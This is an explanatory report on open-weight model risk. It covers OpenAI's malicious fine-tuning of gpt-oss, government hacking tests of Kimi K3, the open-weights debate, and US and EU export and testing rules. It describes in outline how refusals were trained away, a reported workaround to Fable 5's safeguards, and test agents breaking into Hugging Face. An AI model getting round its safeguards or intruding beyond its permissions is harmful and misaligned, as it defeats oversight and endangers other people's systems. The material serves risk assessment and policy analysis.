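OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights to produce each token. The larger model has 117 billion weights, and training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each of its layers has 128 groups of weights, called experts, and a small component picks four of them for each token, so only about 5 billion weights are active at a time.

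The model therefore needs only about 10 billion operations per token, at two operations per active weight, which is roughly a thirty-fourth of what GPT-3 needs. Its compressed weights take up about 65 gigabytes and fit on one specialized chip. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The licence lets anyone modify the models and use them commercially.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

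Developers of open-weight models had mostly tested how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued that this was the wrong test because a determined attacker would modify the model before using it. They took the attacker's role and fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

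The researchers imagined an attacker who had machine-learning skills, could collect specialist data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's training software, which was probably better than anything such an attacker would have.

OpenAI asked whether fine-tuning could bring the model to the level it calls High. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

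The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate on them to nearly 0% and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it to answer specialist biology questions using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs.

The table compares the fine-tuned models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

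| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | About the same |
| Tacit knowledge of biology, multiple choice | One point higher | About the same as Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Higher |
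| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The troubleshooting test was meant to measure know-how. Biologists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory but that nobody could find online. They then introduced a mistake into a step, such as homogenizing a tissue, and described what would go wrong. Even without malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss diagnosed these mistakes better than the other open models. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that the models were far worse than human experts at tasks such as debugging procedures. The weights therefore contain some, but not all, of the advice a newcomer would once have needed from an experienced colleague. A written test also can't show whether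 the newcomer could carry out the corrected step.

Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general errors, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws in private might be able to make that many attempts, but a victim would probably notice them on a live system.

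OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field. The company then released the model. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their method and kept the altered weights private.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they might have underestimated what a real attacker could do. Their training sets were small, their software tools were basic, and an attacker could train the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. The filter seemed to make little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts to its biology data.

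### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The High level is an absolute standard because it does not depend on what other developers have released. Comparing gpt-oss with other open models measures its marginal risk, which is small if an attacker can already download a model nearly as good. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in its earlier releases.

The argument is sound for a single release, but each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a model that scores 100 on some scale is seriously useful to a novice weapon-maker, and the best open model scores 60. A developer releases a model that scores 64 and truthfully describes the increase as small. The next developer compares its model with that one and releases it at 68. After ten such releases, each adding only four points, the best open model scores 100.

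Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk too, so that a series of releases would not "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels".

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its competitors, which might have caught up after the same treatment, so the study may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. It may also have understated this, because it did not account for how easy each model is to run and fine-tune, an omission they acknowledged. Models with the same score can differ in this respect. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, almost six times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and an attacker with a single chip would find the smaller model far more convenient.

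The marginal-risk argument resembles the claim that another group would soon publish anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to set aside. It is stronger because the other group has already published and nobody can undo that. But it gives a developer no reason to consider how the next developer will use its model to justify another release. A fixed threshold does give a reason, provided that the tests can detect when a model is close to the threshold and that someone other than the developer can enforce it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

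### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced the open model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times that of gpt-oss-120b. If Moonshot compressed all of these weights as tightly as OpenAI compressed most of those in gpt-oss, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialized chips.

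Few individuals have that much hardware, so most people who want to use K3 have to pay a company that hosts it. A company or a state agency can afford to run a private copy. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that, unlike R1, K3 was not priced as a cheap substitute for closed models.

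Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but generally outperformed the other models Moonshot tested. On FrontierSWE, a set of programming tasks, K3 scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Fable 5 and 71.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a difficult exam across many academic subjects, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3. Users comparing answers on the website Arena ranked K3 above both closed models in one kind of web programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

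The scores in the launch post warrant some caution. Moonshot chose the tests, ran K3 at its highest effort setting and used different supporting software for different models. Moonshot also conceded that K3 was noticeably less pleasant to use than the two leading models. In *On Kimi K3*, a commentary on the release, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical work.

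Moonshot published the weights on 27 July with a technical report and some of its training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). According to notes by Diogenes / Oratis (*Kimi K3*), the 47-page report explains how Moonshot trained the model on progressively longer texts, from 8,000 tokens to a million, and how it trained nine specialist versions and distilled them into one model. Moonshot released six engineering programs under permissive licences but put the weights under a more restrictive licence of its own. Competitors thus received more know-how than they would have from the weights alone.

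Moonshot published much less about safety. The launch post has 35 rows of test scores in programming, office work, reasoning and vision, but none for safety. Its closest statement about safety is a warning that K3 can be too proactive and "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Diogenes / Oratis's notes do mention an evaluation of hacking ability.

### The government tests of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a hosted version of K3 and published their results four days before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 better at hacking than any earlier open model but well behind the best American models.

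Models were tested on exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running arbitrary code, which K3 never achieved. The most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, averaged 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Because K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulation also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

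AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much help a criminal could get from each model. A criminal who opens an account with an American company would face filters and monitoring, so K3's 17 steps may be more useful in practice than a closed model's 28.5.

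These filters might explain part of the gap. The Decoder suggested that if Moonshot had distilled Claude, K3 would have learned little advanced hacking from it, because Anthropic blocks such requests. Outsiders can't inspect Moonshot's training data to check this.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached a similar conclusion about K3's ability. The security company noted that at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model had scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and K3 followed that summer. The best closed models were still clearly better at the hardest operations.

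### Removing safeguards

In a May 2026 test by the Financial Times, removing the safeguards from open models took only minutes. OpenAI had already shown with gpt-oss that a model could stop refusing requests without losing its abilities.

The developer of an open model has no interface through which to monitor use, so it depends mainly on these trained refusals. Some open models refuse so little that users hardly need to remove the refusals. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers easily got round the refusals.

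Refusals still stop people who ask for something dangerous on impulse and would not look for an altered copy. Removing refusals adds no new ability, so a model with no useful knowledge of weapons is harmless in that respect either way. For this reason, a developer needs to test what the model can do once the refusals are gone. On the questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored human experts.

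### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If open models always lag behind closed ones, defenders have time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no safeguards.

Several organizations have estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that an open model matches and comparing their release dates. Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests of general ability. CAISI used its own combined measure, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later estimate, from October 2026, for hacking alone.

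| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two general estimates differ by a factor of two, at least partly because Epoch AI averaged over the leading open models, while CAISI tested one of them and used different tasks. If developers tune their models to well-known tests, as Mowshowitz suspects Moonshot does, public benchmarks will understate the lag. He guessed that K3's lag was six months, and at least four.

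AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its figures the gap in hacking had narrowed. It cautioned that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tried to get the best performance out of them. It also considered the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them, and it did not claim that open models would match the latest closed ones on the same schedule. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Three months later, K3 was still far behind the leading American models, which fits AISI's estimate but doesn't confirm it.

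If closed models improve faster than before, a four-month lag also means a larger gap in ability than it used to. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 index points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Price can matter as much as ability to an attacker who needs many attempts. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

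### The case for open weights

After K3 appeared, reports spread that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter on X, and Microsoft published it with a longer list of signatories, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August.

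The August list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but not Anthropic. Several signatories keep their own best models closed, and the letter does not commit any of them to releasing weights.

The economic argument for open weights is that a small company, university or hospital can adapt a model without paying to train one, and that competition among developers and hosts lowers prices. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can change or withdraw a model they depend on.

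The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws only in models they can examine. They write that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", whereas closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the government to pay for shared computing and data, and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

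Many of them have a financial interest in this position. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, cloud companies rent out those chips, and firms such as the programming service Replit build products on other developers' models. These interests may explain why so many companies signed, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website within days. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control.

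His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and never releases. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open models may be riskier here, because developers cannot monitor them or take them back. But banning American companies from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

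Amodei asks for three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests for hacking, biology and alignment before release, with exemptions for the weaker models that start-ups and academics build.

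He too has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with K3. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American companies from competition and said this had never been his aim. The measures he proposed on chips and distillation would also hold back competitors such as Moonshot, whatever his reasons.

### The factual disagreements

Both sides reject a blanket ban and want the law to deal with improper distillation. They disagree mainly about whether wide access to a powerful model helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories believe it does, while Amodei thinks the opposite is "at least as likely".

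The signatories had a good example from computer security that July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and defenders used open models in the aftermath. The attack came from a closed developer's own systems, so it also supports the claim that closed models are not safe by default. But one incident is weak evidence of whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, open models help defence most where an effective fix exists and spreads quickly, as it often does in software.

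Biology is Amodei's main example on the other side. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. There is little public evidence of such a model. OpenAI found no High capability in gpt-oss, but gpt-oss is much smaller than K3 and was released a year earlier, and AISI and CAISI tested K3 only for hacking. The outcome may therefore differ between fields, in which case a single rule for all open models would be a poor one.

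People also disagree about whether openness produces better safeguards. Outsiders found the weakness in Evo 2's data filtering because they had the weights to fine-tune, and AISI says some of its own safety research needs access to weights. Both examples show that openness helps people find flaws. Fixing those flaws is harder because copies of the old weights stay in use. Amodei points to early research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer. AISI thinks no current method guarantees safety, although several together could reduce the risk.

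Amodei wants pre-release tests to answer these questions, whereas the signatories' emphasis on demonstrated harms could mean waiting until a model has hurt someone. Waiting is reasonable for a hosted model, which its developer can correct or withdraw, but much less so for released weights, which nobody can recall.

The gpt-oss study shows that a willing company can carry out a demanding test, but outsiders can do much less in the days before a release. When AISI and CAISI assessed K3, they did not have the weights, so they could not fine-tune the model as an attacker might. Neither had the authority to make a Beijing company delay the release.

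Amodei accepts that testing must be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons. President Xi Jinping spoke about the risks of open source in July 2026, which suggests some shared concern, but his remarks did not commit Chinese developers to the tests Amodei wants.

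## United States export rules: open research and controlled weights

The United States can control what American companies and universities send abroad, though it cannot make a Beijing company delay a release. Its export rules cover information as well as goods. Since the 1980s they have mostly left published science open and controlled unpublished know-how. Officials designed that distinction for papers, machines and factories, not for model weights.

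### From products to know-how

In 1976 a Defense Department task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments, reviewed the controls on technology exports to the Soviet Union and its allies. The Bucy report concluded that the government was paying too much attention to products. A country that learns to design and manufacture computer chips, instead of just buying them, can make as many as it likes and improve them. The task force wanted controls to concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how and the special equipment needed for production.

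It also ranked the ways of transferring technology by how actively the seller teaches the buyer. Building a complete factory abroad and training its staff ranked near the top, and selling a finished product without help ranked near the bottom. This fits what MacKenzie and Spinardi later wrote about tacit knowledge. Congress adopted much of the approach in 1979, when it told the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies.

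By this ranking, a file of weights looks fairly harmless because it is a finished product that comes without instruction. But anyone who has the weights can copy and adapt them, while the buyer of a chip cannot copy the chip. People who have the weights still can't train a better model, so Bucy's advice fits a training recipe better than it fits the weights.

By the early 1980s officials also worried that Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities and conferences. In August 1982, under pressure from the Defense Department, researchers withdrew more than 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. That autumn, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but only a small part of it through universities and open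 scientific communication.

The Corson report recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of production.
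3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For the few projects that met all four criteria but did not need classification, the panel proposed mild restrictions. Researchers would send a manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but could not block publication.

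President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, made classification the government's only means of controlling the results of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, unless a statute provided otherwise. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

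### Published information and fundamental research

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the regulations, unclassified technology or software is "published" if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. Published material is generally outside the regulations, so nobody needs a licence to send it abroad.

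United States export rules also do not cover unpublished results from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted limits on publication for proprietary or national security reasons.

This exclusion matters to universities because the regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Without the exclusion, a professor might need a licence before a doctoral student from China could join a project. American universities therefore commonly refuse research contracts that let a sponsor veto publication or exclude foreign staff. They usually accept a short delay in publication so that the sponsor can remove its confidential information or apply for a patent.

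The exclusion creates more legal work for a team that practises graded disclosure, of the kind Navaie proposed, than for one that releases everything. If a university team publishes a paper but withholds the trained weights because they are hazardous, it can't rely on the exclusion for the weights, since it no longer intends to publish them. A foreign student's access to them could then require a licence. The licence requirement would apply only to weights in a controlled category, which few if any university models fall into.

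### Bernstein and the encryption program

Computer code was the earlier case of a text that is also a tool. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. According to the news outlet SAN, the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence first, so he sued.

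Bernstein argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered source code because it is a language in which programmers explain ideas to one another. Programmers do use it that way, but the government was also right when it argued that an encryption program scrambles messages whatever its author meant to express.

A related case from 1994 showed how hard it was to separate open publication from controlled software. The State Department decided that a cryptography textbook containing printed source code could be exported freely, but that a disk holding the same code needed a licence, even though a foreign reader could type the code from the book into a computer.

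A federal judge ruled in Bernstein's favour in 1996, and President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list that November. In 1999 an appeals panel found the limits on publication unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. It never completed the rehearing because regulators loosened the rules again, so the case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In 2000 an appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, another encryption case, that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts may consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified.

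Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers write code that other people can read, but a training program produces the weights, and nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks. SAN cites Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who sees no reason to automatically protect the distribution of weights, although he would treat academic research and readable source code differently. The opposing argument is that scientists study weights to understand how models work, and a ban on publishing them would stop that communication. No court had decided the question when SAN reported on it in summer 2026.

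### The 2025 rule on model weights

In 2024, before the Commerce Department controlled any model weights, its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting open ones. According to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions and thought a ban would also prevent researchers and regulators from learning about the risks. It recommended a continuing programme to collect and evaluate evidence and act if necessary, and it left open the option of restricting weights later.

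In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), covered advanced chips and "certain closed" model weights. The rule added entry 4E091, for model weights, to the control list. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the entry covered any closed-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 317 times as many as were used to train GPT-3.

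Companies could not send such weights to China, Russia or other countries under American arms embargoes. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that in other foreign countries, only companies headquartered in the most trusted countries could store them, in data centres that met strict standards for security and staff. The rule treated weights much as the Bucy report had recommended the government treat manufacturing know-how.

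Open-weight models of any size were exempt. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg pointed out that closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, even if their training had passed the threshold. BIS justified exempting open models partly by their benefits and partly by the fact that they were then weaker than the best closed ones.

Oddly, a developer could not send controlled weights to one customer in China, but the weights were no longer controlled if the developer posted them on a public website, where everyone in China could download them. The usual reason for exempting published information is that requiring a licence cannot keep information secret when it is already public. This makes sense for a file that has been online for a month, but it is a poor reason to exempt the act of publication, which gives the file to every country at once.

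Few companies would have published their weights to avoid the rule, because a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train is worth more when customers must pay for it. In practice the rule relied on commercial secrecy to keep the most capable weights private, and required a licence from companies that wanted to transfer them. It did not stop a developer from giving its model away for strategic reasons or because its income came from elsewhere.

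The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, on the reasoning that exporting them would add little risk beyond what the open model already posed. As worded, the exemption meant that a Chinese company could have freed an American model from control by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

Publishing something does not always free it from export controls. When Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list, the regulations still covered certain encryption software after someone had published it. BIS could in principle write a similar exception for weights, but it would then face a lawsuit like Bernstein's.

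The AI Diffusion Rule never operated as planned. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. This announcement did not repeal the rule, though many accounts say it did. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, Commerce said it had only begun rescinding the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 12 May 2026.

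BIS had sent a final rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review that February, but withdrew the final rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). GAO also concluded that the promise not to enforce the existing rule was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. In May 2026, a company with a very large closed model was therefore subject to a licensing requirement that the government had said it would not enforce.

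### The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to devise classified tests of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not mention open weights, and its section on testing specifically does not authorize the government to require a license to publish or release a model.

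Ten days later the Commerce Department used another route to require a licence for two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from hacking tasks. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the commerce secretary's letter, which required a licence for any transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners living in the United States, such as Anthropic's own foreign employees.

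Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's customers sent requests to its servers and received answers, as GPT-3's customers had, so the order did not concern a transfer of weights. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked whether the supposed export was the weights, the act of running the model, or the ability itself. Export rules deal with someone handing over an identifiable item, and a service that answers questions fits that description poorly.

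For legal authority, Lutnick relied on a law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about the risk that foreign military intelligence services will obtain an item. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, considered both uses new. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

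The factual basis was also disputed. Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said it had seen this technique find only minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Hoefer noted that a single-source report gave a different reason: that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

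On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked what standard the department had applied, whether it had followed the required public notice process, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability. If those models did, the order would have kept foreigners from a monitored service while leaving an unmonitored substitute online.

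Commerce then relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day (Fortune, 2026). DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

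Shevlane had argued that structured access gives regulators a company they can instruct. In this case, the government stopped access to a model within hours, which it could not have done if users had downloaded the weights. But the episode also showed a drawback that his argument leaves out. If a government can withdraw a hosted model without publishing its reasons, customers have an incentive to prefer a model that nobody can withdraw.

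Dawn found business users drawing that conclusion. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The order can explain little of that fall because most of the period came before it, and Dawn also mentions the rising price of closed models. The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave customers another reason to worry. At the government's request, OpenAI at first offered it only to a small group of partners, and officials approved each one.

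An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the June order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export laws. The suit did not raise the First Amendment, as SAN observed, so the case was unlikely to settle whether weights are speech.

### The Corson criteria applied to weights

The House members wanted to know what principle separated a restricted model from an unrestricted one. The Corson panel's criteria, though written for university research, are one possible answer. They could apply to a developer who wants to publish the weights of a general language model that is good at hacking, if any rival state replaces the Soviet Union in the criteria.

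| Criterion | One of the best closed models | A model no better than Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid development and a short path to application | Met | Met |
| Direct military use, or dual use with production techniques | Met | Met |
| Significant military benefit to a rival in the near term | Probably met | Not met |
| No source outside the United States and equally secure allies | Met for some months | Not met |

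Weights meet the first criterion more fully than anything the panel had in mind, because a recipient can run the model the same day. A model that finds unknown software flaws and writes programs to exploit them also meets the second, because it has an obvious use for a military intelligence service.

The third criterion depends on what the rival already has. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in the British and American hacking tests of July 2026, so a rival that relied on open models would have gained from the American weights. A state may have secretly trained a model better than K3, in which case it would gain less, but nobody outside that state can check. Publishing a model no better than K3 would give a rival very little, because K3 is already online.

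A closed model meets the fourth criterion only for a limited time. No one but the developer has the model's weights, but a rival wants its abilities, and open models have recently matched closed ones at hacking within months. A restriction that was justified at first could therefore be pointless half a year later. The 2025 rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one for the same reason. Under the Corson panel's test, the government could reasonably restrict a new leading model but should review the restriction every few months.

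A paper describing how a developer trained the model would be a harder case. Training methods are techniques of production, so they could meet the second criterion. Only a state or company with enormous computing power could use them. If that state's engineers already knew most of the methods, the paper would not meet the third criterion. Kimi K3's published report suggests that Chinese engineers already know a great deal about them.

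The criteria have a serious gap for weights. They test for military benefit to a hostile state, because in 1982 nobody else could have done much with an advanced technology. A model whose main danger was helping a lone attacker spread a virus might give no army any advantage, in which case it would pass as safe to publish. The panel also assumed that a mistake in either direction was tolerable. Since nobody can recall released weights, doubtful cases deserve more caution than the panel allowed.

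### Open-weight models and federal testing

On 4 August 2026 the White House told AI companies how the voluntary testing in Trump's June order would work. The framework left out open-weight models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the government did not plan to publish the framework, so its terms are known only from people who described them to journalists.

The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the US government would not test Chinese open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American coverage, described an exemption for American open models. According to Xinhua, the framework applied only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might still review an open model later if its abilities increased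 sharply. Together, the reports suggest that the exemption covered open models from both countries.

Testing was voluntary, so the exemption changed little in law and was more important as a statement of priorities. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that regulation would strangle the industry. The decision also went against Dario Amodei, who had asked for compulsory tests of both open and closed models.

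The argument for exempting open-weight models from export licensing does not justify exempting them from testing before release. A licence is useless once the weights are public, but a pre-release test takes place while the developer still has the only copy. Washington's lack of authority over Chinese companies is no reason to exempt American developers from testing.

A better justification is that the best open models have been weaker than the best closed ones, so the government might sensibly spend its testers' time on closed models. By testing those, it also learns what open models will probably be able to do a few months later, but only while open models lag. If Xinhua's account is right, officials kept the option of testing an open model that caught up, but its weights might already be public by the time its abilities were evident.

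### The European Union's exemptions

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also treats open models more leniently. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from this requirement if it publishes the weights, along with information on the model's structure and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

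The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the category. Developers must test these models, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

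Under the American rule of 2025, publishing the largest models' weights removed those models from control. The European Act spares developers of smaller models some paperwork if they publish the weights, but the largest models remain subject to safety duties even if their weights are published. The Act does not forbid publishing weights, though a developer has to consider the risks of doing so.

Some of these duties suit open models badly. Protecting weights against theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them, and a developer that learns of a serious incident cannot correct the copies other people hold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that publishes its weights under a licence allowing only research or non-commercial use does not get the lighter treatment.
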